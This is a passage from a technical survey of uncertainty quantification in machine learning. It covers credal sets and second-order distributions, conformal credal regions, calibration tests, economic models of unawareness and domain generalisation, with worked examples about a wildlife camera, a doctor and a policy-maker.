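Using length for segments and area for two-dimensional sets does not help. As a triangle flattens into a segment, its area shrinks towards zero, and the score then jumps to the segment's length. A thin triangle can also score lower than a segment inside it. Sale and colleagues considered a second fix, which replaces the flat set with a full-dimensional one of matching volume, but this is not continuous either.

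They also warn that, with many classes, volume becomes very sensitive to small changes in a set's boundary. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction reduces its volume by 5% with two classes, by about 37% with ten and by more than 99% with a hundred. Researchers often choose the boundary somewhat arbitrarily, so two reasonable choices could give very different volumes.

### Sets and distributions from the same outputs

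Most comparisons between credal sets and second-order distributions also compare different networks, so it is hard to know what caused any difference in the results. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model produce several predictions for each input and building both representations from them. They built a simple second-order distribution by giving each prediction equal weight, and they built the box credal set from the same predictions.

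The researchers used six families of model. Each deep ensemble had five separately trained networks. Batch, masked and packed ensembles are variants that need less computation and fit four members into one network. The other two families were approximately Bayesian and made ten predictions per input. One used variational inference, and the other used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each pass. They trained every model ten times for each dataset.

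They scored the sets with entropy difference, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. For the distributions, they used three other scores:

- *Mutual information* is the usual entropy-based score for ensembles from the previous section. For the three networks above it is 0.09 bits.
- *Label-wise variance* adds up the variance of each class's probability across the predictions, which gives 0.031.
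- The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the predictions lie, in total, from the single prediction closest to all of them. In the example, network A's prediction is one such centre. Networks B and C would each have to move 0.2 of their probability between classes to match it, so the distance is 0.4.

The first set of tests asked whether each score ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10 faced house numbers (SVHN) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Models trained on six classes of ship faced corrupted versions of the ship images and ship images from other collections. The AUROC figures below are averages over the six families and ten runs:

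| Measure | Built from | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / clothing | Ships / corrupted | Ships / other ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.877 |
| Entropy difference | Set | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 | 0.852 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.882 |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.866 |
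| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.869 |

For house numbers, the best set measure beat the best distribution measure by 1.3 points. The best and worst measures within each representation were about five points apart. Comparing the generalised Hartley measure with mutual information would make sets look much better than distributions, while comparing entropy difference with the Wasserstein distance would make them look much worse.

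The choice of model mattered even more in some tests. On ships from other collections, the generalised Hartley measure had an AUROC of 0.940 with packed ensembles and 0.752 with variational inference.

The researchers repeated the tests with models trained on images of clothing or house numbers. A set measure had the highest average in all eight pairs of collections. It was the generalised Hartley measure in seven pairs and entropy difference in the eighth, where models trained on clothing were tested on CIFAR-10. Entropy difference had come last on both ship tests.

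In selective prediction, the Wasserstein distance had or tied for the highest average area under the accuracy curve on all six datasets, but it never led the generalised Hartley measure by more than 0.0003. It still did better overall in statistical tests across repeated runs because the tiny differences were consistent. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gaps to the measures sharing one model's predictions and often rejecting similar images, and to the models already being accurate before rejecting any. They conclude that neither representation is better in general and that results depend on the measure, the task, the model and the data.

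Entropy difference had the lowest average in all six selective-prediction tests. A likely reason is that many classification errors occur when two classes are almost equally probable, where disagreement barely changes entropy.

### What a set adds to the predictions behind it

A box contains only information about a photograph that is already in the networks' outputs, and it discards some of that information because it records the lowest and highest probabilities but not how many networks gave them. Suppose there are two classes, and four networks give fox a probability of 0.9 while the fifth gives it 0.5. The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9. If one of the four gave 0.5 instead, the box would stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance would double from 0.4 to 0.8.

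Set measures therefore give full weight to a single network whose prediction differs from the others. This may help to detect unfamiliar images, if one such network in five is enough to identify them. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the success of the generalised Hartley measure to its detailed description of the set. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

In the previous section, treating an ordinary ensemble as a box raised its average AUROC by about a point. In this experiment, deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.782 using mutual information and 0.795 using the entropy difference of the box. But the Wasserstein distance reached 0.833 without using a set, so some of the benefit that researchers credit to credal sets may come from replacing mutual information with a better score.

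A set's lower probabilities can still support cautious decisions, such as acting only when the action is acceptable under every distribution in the set. Researchers may also claim that the set contains the true distribution. Taking the extremes of five networks' outputs gives no reason to believe that claim, and a high AUROC does not test it.

### Conformal credal sets

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out examples to decide how large a set of answers must be to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to whole distributions. The method needs a trained classifier and a separate *calibration set*, in which every example has a distribution over labels instead of a single label.

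Suppose ten rangers label each of 99 photographs, and their votes give a distribution $\lambda$ for each one. With an error level $\alpha = 0.1$, the method works as follows:

1. Score how well each photograph's votes match the classifier's output $p(x)$, using $e(x, \lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(x)$. If the votes are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the classifier gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.51.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the tenth lowest as a threshold $\tau$. In general, with $n$ examples, the threshold is the score at position $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$.
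3. For a new photograph, keep every distribution $\lambda$ with $e(x, \lambda) \ge \tau$.

The score is a weighted average, so any mixture of two distributions that pass the threshold also passes it. The set of passing distributions is therefore convex, and it is closed because it includes the distributions that score exactly $\tau$.

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 photographs and the new one is equally likely. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It falls below $\tau$ only if it is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. So the set contains the new photograph's label distribution with probability at least 0.9, even if the classifier is poor.

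That probability is an average over calibration sets and new photographs. The method could have 90% coverage overall but much lower coverage on photographs taken in snow. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that, with a finite sample, they cannot give the same guarantee for each kind of input separately.

The guarantee also applies to the distribution that the labelling process would produce. Ten rangers' votes only estimate a photograph's true label probabilities, and a different group of rangers might vote differently. If each calibration photograph has a single label, the method still works, but it covers distributions that put all their probability on that label.

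### Coverage without a useful width

The score in step 1 makes the width of the sets hard to interpret. With $\tau = 0.5$, four possible classifier outputs give these ranges for fox:

| Classifier's output (fox, badger, deer) | Probability of a fox within the set |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.53 to 1 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.60 to 1 |
| (0.55, 0.25, 0.2) | 0.83 to 1 |
| (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | No distribution passes |

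The set narrows as the classifier becomes less confident, and eventually becomes empty. More disagreement among the rangers across the calibration set would lower $\tau$ and widen all the sets. But for an individual photograph, a wide set under this score can mean that the classifier is confident. The coverage guarantee still holds because it applies only on average.

Caprio and colleagues claim that their sets can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, using the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric part. In two medical examples, the lowest entropy was zero, so all the uncertainty (1.09 and 0.99 bits) counted as epistemic. They explain that each set included a distribution that gave one label probability 1, and that more data might have confirmed that label.

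With this score, the method would report no aleatoric uncertainty for any photograph, even one that had divided the rangers evenly. The distribution with the highest score always puts all its probability on the classifier's top class, so its entropy is zero. If any distribution passes the threshold, this one does too. Caprio and colleagues mention that other researchers have explored different scores, which might avoid both problems.

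### Tests with disagreeing labels

Caprio and colleagues tested their method on an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples, on 1,947 skin conditions that experts had rated as low, medium or high risk, and on 3,000 human-labelled images from CIFAR-10H. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The sets contained the annotators' distribution at about the chosen rate of $1 - \alpha$.

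Users often want a short list of labels instead of a set of distributions. The method returns the shortest list whose lower probability is at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a second error level. The list contains the correct label with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, which is about 0.90 when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. In the experiments, these lists reached the required coverage and were usually shorter than those of an earlier conformal method with the same guarantee. Giving more of the permitted error to $\alpha$ than to $\delta$ made the lists even shorter.

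After publication, the researchers corrected an error in a related theorem about events that seem unlikely. In the corrected version, the probability that an event is assigned an upper probability of at most $\delta$ and still occurs is at most $\delta + (1-\delta)\alpha$, or 0.0975 when $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.05. This bound is higher than $\delta$ because the set can miss the true distribution. The correction does not affect the experiments.

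The image test also shows how much the guarantee depends on the list of outcomes. To keep the results easy to plot and compute, the researchers used only images of aeroplanes, cars and birds. The annotators had chosen from ten classes, so the researchers deleted votes for the other seven and rescaled the rest to sum to one. If 40 people had labelled an image as a bird, 8 as a frog and 2 as an aeroplane, the target would become 0.95 for bird and 0.05 for aeroplane. The coverage results therefore apply to the edited votes, which exclude any doubt about the other seven classes. In the camera example, the guarantee would fail for a raccoon because its photograph is not exchangeable with those of the three listed animals and because no distribution over those animals correctly describes its label.

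### Testing a set with ordinary labels

Most datasets have one label per image, so nobody can check directly whether a set contains the true distribution. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, test a weaker property instead. A predictor $f$ is *calibrated* if, for every class $k$ and every possible output $s$,

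$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = s) = s_k.$$

Among all the photographs for which a calibrated classifier outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% show foxes, 30% badgers and 10% deer. If the credal set for every input contains the true distribution, choosing that distribution each time gives a calibrated predictor. So if no way of choosing one member per input gives a calibrated predictor, the set must exclude the true distribution for some inputs.

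The null hypothesis is that some mixture of the networks is calibrated, where the weights in the mixture can change from one input to the next. Mortier and colleagues' earlier test, from 2023, required the same weights for every input, which ignores the possibility that one network is better calibrated in daylight and another at night. The new test has four steps:

1. On separate data, train a small neural network to choose the mixing weights for each input. Its loss combines a measure of predictive accuracy with an estimate of calibration error.
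2. Apply these weights to the test data and calculate the calibration error of the combined predictor.
3. Simulate the errors that would arise by chance if this predictor were perfectly calibrated, by drawing new labels from its own predictions. The experiments did this 100 times.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the observed error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

On artificial data with known true probabilities, the new test's rate of false rejections was usually close to the chosen level, while the earlier test rejected too rarely. With two classes, the new test sometimes rejected true hypotheses too often, because weights learned on one sample did not always suit another. It usually detected sets that excluded the truth, even narrowly, although one of the four measures of calibration error was unreliable.

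The researchers then tested deep ensembles of ten networks and two kinds of dropout network, each with two architectures. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used two measures of calibration error, for a total of 24 tests. The models failed 4 of the 12 tests on CIFAR-10 and 8 of the 12 on CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles passed all four of their tests on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they passed with the measure based on log loss but failed with the one based on squared differences, so the result depended partly on the choice of measure.

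The second half of the test gave the same verdict for the plain average of the networks as for the learned weights in all 24 cases, so letting the weights vary between images did not save any set from rejection in these experiments. A better search might still find a calibrated mixture that the small network missed, so a rejection on real data is strong evidence against a set but not proof.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. One dropout network passed with both error measures, although it classified only 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Suppose 60% of the camera's photographs show foxes, 30% badgers and 10% deer. A classifier that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is perfectly calibrated, even if every photograph clearly shows one animal. Any credal predictor whose set always contains that distribution satisfies the null hypothesis, whether or not the set also contains the true distribution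 for each photograph. A predictor that always outputs the set of all distributions satisfies it too, so a pass means little unless the sets are also reasonably narrow.

The test also assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. If 5% of the photographs taken after deployment showed raccoons, no mixture could be calibrated, because every mixture gives foxes, badgers and deer a total probability of 1, and they would appear only 95% of the time. The test could not detect this if all its photographs were labelled as foxes, badgers or deer, and the labels simulated in step 3 would come from the same list.

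## Whether a credal set can represent unawareness

The sets described so far express doubt about things that someone has listed, such as the frequencies of three animals, the weights of a network or the predictions of several networks. In a model from economics, a set of distributions comes from something the agent has never considered. This model carries over to machine learning for some distinctions that a learner has missed, so a wide credal set could be a sign of that kind of unawareness. The model does not carry over to outcomes missing from the learner's list.

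### One prior for each way an unconsidered fact could turn out

*Ambiguity and Awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2020) describes the world by a finite list of propositions, each true or false. A state assigns a truth value to every proposition, so $N$ propositions give $2^N$ states. A fully aware agent has considered every proposition and holds a single distribution $\pi^*$ over these states. A partly aware agent has considered only some propositions, so she can't tell apart states that differ only in the others. The paper gives her one prior for each combination of truth values of the propositions she hasn't considered.

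Suppose a doctor is wondering whether a patient will fall ill and has never considered that the patient might carry a certain gene. The gene has a probability of 0.3. Illness has a probability of 0.6 in people with the gene and 0.1 in people without it. A fully aware doctor would hold this distribution:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| No gene | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
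| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The unaware doctor has only two states, "ill" and "well". Her credal set consists of two priors and all their mixtures. One prior is the fully aware distribution conditional on the gene, which gives illness a probability of 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. The other is the same distribution conditional on the gene's absence, which gives 0.07/0.70 = 0.1. Her probability of illness therefore ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. Once she becomes aware of the gene, she has four states and a single prior, which gives illness a probability of exactly 0.25, although she still doesn't know whether this patient carries the gene.

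In general, let $A$ be the propositions the agent has considered, and let $\bar{s}$ be one assignment of true and false to all the others. Her credal set is

$$\Pi_A = \text{convex hull of } \{\pi^*(\cdot \mid \bar{s}) : \text{all possible } \bar{s}\}.$$

An agent who has not considered $K$ of the $N$ propositions has $2^{N-K}$ states and up to $2^K$ priors before mixing. With three propositions, she has two states and up to four priors after considering one, four states and up to two priors after considering two, and eight states and one prior after considering all three.

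Each new prior agrees with a mixture of two old priors on the old states, so growing awareness can only narrow the range for an old event or leave it unchanged. The range also always contains the fully aware probability, because that probability is an average of the conditional priors. This is guaranteed only because the set is defined from the fully aware probability, and a set built from a handful of networks has no such guarantee.

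New information, unlike new awareness, updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people who will fall ill and 20% of those who will not, whether or not they carry the gene. After a positive result, the unaware doctor's range moves from 0.1–0.6 to 0.31–0.86, while a fully aware doctor's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.57. The result also raises the probability of the gene from 0.3 to 0.48, which favours the higher prior. The unaware doctor cannot use this, because she has no proposition about the gene and the rule keeps every prior. Credal Bayesian deep learning also keeps every prior.

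### How an unaware agent could arrive at the set

The range from 0.1 to 0.6 comes from conditioning on the gene, which someone who has never thought of the gene cannot do. The working paper *Ambiguity and awareness* (2019) illustrates the problem with an urn in which two quantities, $i$ and $j$, determine the colour of each ball. The agent is unaware that $j$ matters. Grant and colleagues concede that she cannot formulate the full distribution over both quantities, but say she "may entertain" the two conditional distributions for $i$. She could therefore hold the set, but this does not explain how she would find it.

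Their formal derivation doesn't explain it either. It rests on an axiom they call Unanimity. By this axiom, a partly aware agent prefers one action to another under every prior in her set exactly when a fully aware agent would prefer it however the unconsidered propositions turned out. The formula for $\Pi_A$ follows from this and some standard axioms. But the axiom already makes her preferences depend on facts she has never considered. Grant and colleagues defend it by arguing that if some value of a hidden fact reversed the ranking of two actions, representative and accurate evidence would reflect the reversal, even for someone who did not know its cause.

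The published version gives an example of such evidence. A policy-maker facing an epidemic must choose between a cheap hygiene campaign and a quarantine. She knows that the campaign's success depends on whether people comply, but she has not thought of household size. The campaign works with probability 7/11 (about 0.64) where households are small and 9/26 (about 0.35) where they are large. Success rates in trials from several countries differ by more than chance can explain, so she can see that the countries differ in some way that matters, but she doesn't know what it is.

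Grant and colleagues consider three responses. The policy-maker could average the trials, but they regard the average as certain to be wrong for her country, which belongs to one particular, unidentified group. She could weight each trial by how closely she thinks its population resembles her own, which amounts to a second-order distribution. She could defend the trial results to the public or to another policy-maker, but not the weights, which are guesses. Or she could report the whole range.

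The choice between them affects what she does. The campaign is worth 1 if it succeeds. The quarantine is worth 1/2 if it works, which has probability 4/5, so its expected value is 0.40. If she compares the options by their worst-case expected value, the campaign is worth only 0.35 and she chooses the quarantine. A fully aware policy-maker gives small households a probability of 11/24, so the campaign succeeds with probability 23/48, or about 0.48, and she chooses it instead. Grant and colleagues interpret the unaware policy-maker's choice as an instance of the precautionary principle.

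The trials help because they already divide the data by the hidden fact. If the doctor instead had one large collection of records that represented the whole population, she would see that 25% of people fall ill. That single probability would be right for a randomly chosen patient, even though she had never heard of the gene. Unawareness therefore does not produce a credal set by itself, but it does when the evidence comes in groups that differ in the hidden fact and the agent keeps them apart.

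Real groups would rarely divide as cleanly as the model requires. If 90% of one clinic's patients carry the gene and 20% of another's do, the clinics' illness rates are 0.55 and 0.20, so the doctor's range would be 0.20 to 0.55 instead of 0.1 to 0.6. Grant and colleagues similarly point out that most countries would have a mixture of large and small households.

The policy-maker also suspects that she is missing something. In a preprint from April 2020, Grant and colleagues call her "cognizant" of unknown differences. They explain in a footnote that they avoided "aware" because, on plausible definitions, being aware that one is unaware of some proposition is contradictory. Her suspicion is consistent with the KU introspection condition from the first section, which only rules out knowing that one is unaware of a specific event. But someone who suspected nothing would have no reason to report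 a range. This is the position of the ranger who has never thought of raccoons and does not suspect that the list of animals is incomplete.

Grant and colleagues also compare their model with the use of latent variables in statistics, which affect the data but have not been measured. They liken an unaware agent to a statistician who fits two separate models, one for each value of the variable, and reports the range between them. A statistician who is aware of the variable but cannot observe it fits one model that mixes the two, and one who can observe it includes it like any other measurement. The comparison is least convincing for the unaware agent, because someone who sorts records by a variable has already thought of it, unless something else, such as the country of a trial, has sorted them for her.

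### When a discovery widens the set

Becoming aware of the gene narrows the doctor's range to a point only because in the model she also learns the gene's exact probability. Suppose she discovers the gene but knows only that between 20% and 50% of people carry it. Her probability of illness then runs from 0.20 to 0.35. If she has no idea how common the gene is, it still runs from 0.1 to 0.6, as it did before the discovery, though she now knows that it depends on the gene's frequency.

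Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, describe an agent who begins with a single distribution and may end up with a set, because she discovers new states whose probabilities she does not know. Two conditions link her old and new beliefs. The first keeps the original states unambiguous but allows the new ones to be ambiguous. The second keeps the relative probabilities of the original states the same.

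Suppose the camera's designers give fox 0.6, badger 0.3 and deer 0.1, and then learn that raccoons and coypus also live in the area. A set that meets both conditions could give fox 0.54, badger 0.27 and deer 0.09 in every member, leaving 0.10 for the two new animals together. The probability of a raccoon could then range from 0 to 0.10. If they instead learn that there are two species of deer, "deer" could keep its probability of 0.1, while the probability of each species ranged from 0 to 0.1. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid use this pattern to reinterpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over newly discovered ones.

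The second condition comes from *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the agent's beliefs before and after the discovery, and $E$ and $F$ are any two events she could already describe. *Unforeseen Evidence* proposes a more general rule that adds a step of conditioning on evidence, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which that step changes nothing. The difference matters in practice because discoveries often bring evidence with them. A ranger who becomes aware of raccoons by finding tracks beside the badgers' sett may also have reason to change the odds of badger against fox.

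In the model from Grant, Meneghel and Tourky's *Learning under unawareness*, newly learned states are ambiguous at first, and the ambiguity shrinks as evidence accumulates. The imprecise Dirichlet model behaves similarly once an analyst has added a new category.

These models are compatible, because a single discovery can narrow the range for an old event while leaving the probability of a new one unconstrained. Together they show that the width of a set is a poor guide to unawareness, and the agent with the narrowest set may have the most reason to worry. An agent who is unaware of the gene has a wide range if she has kept the records of two different clinics separate, but a single probability if she has pooled them.

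### Learning a set from several sources

Some machine-learning methods, like the policy-maker, start with data from several sources that may differ in unknown ways. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) assume $N$ training sets, each from a different distribution, and ask how well a model trained on them will do on data from yet another distribution. They infer a credal set from the training sets to represent the possible distributions. Each member of this set is a distribution over inputs paired with their labels, whereas the sets in earlier sections contained predictions for one photograph.

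The clinics show why such a set can capture a missing distinction. If a share $g$ of a clinic's patients carry the gene, the illness rate is

$$0.6g + 0.1(1-g) = 0.1 + 0.5g.$$

The two clinics have shares of 0.2 and 0.9, so mixtures of their distributions match every population whose share lies between these values. A learner can form the set of these mixtures without measuring the gene or knowing that it exists, even though the mixtures differ in something for which the learner has no variable. To that extent, a credal set can represent the consequences of unawareness, but not the unconsidered fact itself.

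A learner that pools the two clinics' data loses this information. With equal numbers of patients, the pooled illness rate is 0.375, which is wrong for both clinics. Most of the ensembles described earlier are trained on pooled data, so every member learns the same blend of sources. CreDRO, whose networks focus on hard examples to different degrees, might partly recover hidden groups if one group were harder than the rest.

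In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) consider an engineer who trains a diagnostic model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. They call this doubt *generalisation uncertainty* and argue that collecting more data cannot reduce it. More records from the same hospitals would not reduce it, because they only help estimate the existing distributions more precisely, but records from the hospital where the model will be used would.

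Singh and colleagues use a credal set that contains the distributions the model might face. One model is at least as good as another if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set. Often neither of two models is at least as good as the other. Suppose model 1 has an error rate of 5% in hospital A and 30% in hospital B, while model 2 has 20% in both. Model 1 has the better average and model 2 has the better worst case. Singh and colleagues train for a range of attitudes between prioritizing the average and prioritizing the worst case, so the doctor can choose one when using the model and the engineer doesn't have to guess how cautious the doctor will be.

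Singh and colleagues also object to replacing the credal set with a second-order distribution over environments. Following Walley, they argue that using such a distribution to guide action reduces the set to a single average distribution, so the learner again assumes that the new data resemble a known source. The policy-maker who put weights on the trials was in the same position. A Bayesian could accept this and reply that a decision requires some weighting of the environments. Singh and colleagues leave the choice of weighting to the doctor, who may know more about the hospital than the engineer does.

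### A source outside the hull

A third clinic, where nobody carries the gene, has an illness rate of 0.10. The first two clinics gave a range of 0.20 to 0.55, so its rate lies outside the set. More records from those two clinics would only make the learner more certain of the wrong range.

The error can also reverse a choice between models. Suppose model 1 errs on 10% of patients with the gene and 40% of those without it, while model 2 errs on 30% and 36%:

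| | Share with the gene | Model 1 errors | Model 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 90% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Second clinic | 20% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Third clinic | 0% | 40.0% | 36.0% |

Model 1 has lower expected error than model 2 in both of the first two clinics. Expected error under a mixture of populations is a weighted average of their expected errors, so model 1 is also better under every distribution in the set. Singh and colleagues' criterion would therefore rank model 1 above model 2, as would an average or worst-case criterion applied to the two clinics. However, model 2 is better in the third clinic.

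Some approaches explicitly assume that this won't happen. Singh and colleagues describe one family of methods that assumes the new distribution lies in the convex hull of the sources. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues criticise earlier theory for failing when a distribution lies well outside that hull, but their own guarantees assume that the learner has found a credal set containing the new distribution. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sketches a related guarantee for a model trained on data from one member of a credal set. This guarantee also requires that some model in the hypothesis space make no errors under some member of the set. Such theorems apply if the set is wide enough, but they don't show how to tell whether it is.

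One way to widen the set is to let part of each source's distribution be arbitrary. If $L_i$ is the distribution estimated from source $i$, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues consider every distribution of the form

$$(1-\varepsilon_i)\,L_i + \varepsilon_i\,Q,$$

where $Q$ can be any distribution over the same examples and $\varepsilon_i$ is between 0 and 1. They then take the convex hull of all of these. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for both clinics, the range for illness grows from 0.20–0.55 to 0.18–0.595, which still excludes the third clinic's 0.10. Including it requires $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the range is then 0.10 to 0.775, wider than the range between having the gene and not having it. The data from the first two clinics give no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.1.

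Another of their constructions takes the largest probability any source gives each possible example, then rescales these values so that the largest is 1. They illustrate it with three possible examples and four training sets. The largest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the upper probabilities become 0.5, 1 and 0.75. They call the assumption that a fifth source falls within the resulting credal set "quite plausible". It is plausible partly because the set is wide, with all three lower probabilities equal to zero.

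A third construction can produce a credal set that excludes the label frequencies of one of its training sets. In an example from Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, the possible labels are the digits 1 to 10. The first training set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second has six 5s and two 6s. Giving an observed digit a lower probability of zero would discard evidence. To avoid this, the construction uses the digit's smallest frequency among the training sets that contain it, so 4 gets a lower probability of 1/3. But 4 never occurs in the second training set, so a credal set with this bound excludes that training set's frequencies.

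The hull also fails when the sources agree about something that later changes. Suppose the camera's designers collect photographs from two nature reserves. In one, the frequencies are 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for badger and 0.1 for deer, and in the other they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Neither reserve has a deer fence, and the designers never consider fences. Every mixture gives deer a probability of 0.1, so the set represents no uncertainty about that probability. In a fenced reserve with no deer, every distribution in the set would be wrong. A set built from several sources can represent a missing distinction only if the sources differ in it, and nobody can deliberately choose sources that differ in a fact they have not thought of. Collecting from many varied places makes such a difference more likely but does not guarantee it.

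### Outcomes missing from the list

Household size and the gene divide outcomes that the agent already has in mind. The policy-maker can think of the campaign failing, and the doctor can think of the patient falling ill. Grant and colleagues call unawareness of such divisions a coarsening of the state space. They distinguish it from a restriction, in which the agent disregards some possible states or implicitly assumes that some proposition is false. They do not model restriction, which they note can lead to surprise. Coarsening corresponds to refinement in the first section, and restriction, which includes the raccoon example, corresponds to expansion.

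The argument about the raccoon takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be any member of a credal set over fox, badger and deer. Then

$$p(\text{fox}) + p(\text{badger}) + p(\text{deer}) = 1.$$

Add "raccoon" to the outcome space, on the understanding that a photograph shows only one animal. The total cannot exceed 1, so $p(\text{raccoon}) = 0$. This is true of every member, so

$$\overline{P}(\text{raccoon}) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} p(\text{raccoon}) = 0.$$

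The argument holds for a credal set of any width, from a single distribution to the set of all distributions over the three animals. That widest set gives each animal a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Its maximum mean imprecision is 1 and its generalised Hartley measure is 1.58 bits, the largest possible values for three classes. The distributions over four animals form a tetrahedron. The widest set is one face of it, and the corner for "certainly a raccoon" is not on that face.

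Strictly speaking, the classifier gives the raccoon no probability at all, since "raccoon" is not an event in its outcome space. But people who act on the output still can't use the credal set to reserve probability for animals outside that space. For example, a program that sent a photograph to a ranger whenever the lower probability of "fox, badger or deer" fell below 0.95 would never send one, because that lower probability is always 1.

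The economists' test from the first section supports the same conclusion. Under that test, someone is unaware of an event only if both it and its negation are null. In the enlarged outcome space, "raccoon" is null for the credal set, but "not a raccoon" has a lower probability of 1. A user who compared bets by their lower probabilities would therefore pay almost the full prize for a bet on "not a raccoon". The second ranger behaves the same way about wolves. So once someone adds the missing outcome, the credal set represents certainty that it will not occur rather than unawareness of it.

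The prior probability of a raccoon is zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. Adding members to the credal set doesn't help either if they are distributions over the same three animals. Suppose the true distribution for a photograph gives raccoon a probability of 0.9. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Every distribution over the three animals gives raccoon zero, so its distance from the true distribution is at least 0.9. The same is true of the arbitrary part $Q$ in the previous construction, because it is arbitrary only over inputs and labels already in the space.

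Grant and colleagues' way of describing states suggests why a three-class classifier has no outcome for the raccoon. If "fox", "badger" and "deer" are three separate propositions, they have eight combinations of true and false, including one in which all three are false. An agent unaware of raccoons would still have that state. The probability of "none of the three" would be 1 conditional on a raccoon being in front of the camera and 0 conditional on one of the listed animals being there. Her credal set would then run from 0 to 1 on "none of the three", which is a reasonable way to represent an unlisted animal without naming it. A classifier whose three probabilities must sum to one excludes this state, and adding an "other" outcome would restore it.

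Even then, the agent would need evidence to form the first of those priors. The policy-maker had trials from countries with large households, although nobody had labelled them as such. The camera's training data may contain only photographs of foxes, badgers and deer, and any photograph of something else has been labelled as one of the three.

### Whether a sufficiently flexible network avoids the problem

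A defender of neural networks might reply that a large enough network has no blind spots, because of the *universal approximation theorem*. Roughly, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any tolerance, some network with enough hidden units stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on that range. Hüllermeier and Waegeman rely on this kind of flexibility when they allow that ignoring model uncertainty is mostly safe for neural networks.

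Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, are less willing to neglect model uncertainty. A model is *misspecified* when the true distribution is not in the hypothesis space. They argue that every model is misspecified, because models simplify reality, but that most practitioners act as if their hypothesis space were large enough. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and the network may need an exponential number of hidden units. The best function in a larger hypothesis space is also harder to find with limited data, so enlarging the space tends to replace model uncertainty with approximation uncertainty.

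One of their examples shows how a flexible network can still have the wrong form of output. Where a road splits in two, a self-driving car's network predicts the steering position as a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If drivers go left and right equally often, at positions −1 and 1, the best-fitting normal distribution has its peak at 0, between the lanes. More layers would not help, because the restriction is on the shape of the output rather than on how the output depends on the input. Separately trained networks with the same restriction could all put the peak at 0, and a credal set built from them would be narrow. Kato and colleagues argue more generally that members of an ensemble usually come from the same hypothesis space, so their disagreement does not include misspecification.

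Classifiers are less exposed to this problem because their outputs can represent every distribution over the listed classes. The case for neglecting model uncertainty is therefore strongest for them, provided the listed classes and the inputs are right.

Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should include misspecification. Kato and colleagues found that some papers include it, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman's division into model and approximation uncertainty, while many others define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a model's parameters. Two methods can therefore report different amounts of "epistemic uncertainty" simply because they define it differently. Kato and colleagues want a common definition and ways to measure misspecification, but they say it is not yet clear whether anyone can estimate it in practice.

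The broader definition would still leave out the raccoon. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define model uncertainty by comparing the best function in the hypothesis space, $h^*$, with an ideal predictor, $f^*$, which gives the best possible answer for each input:

$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}} \int_{\mathcal{Y}} \ell(y, \hat{y})\, dP(y \mid x).$$

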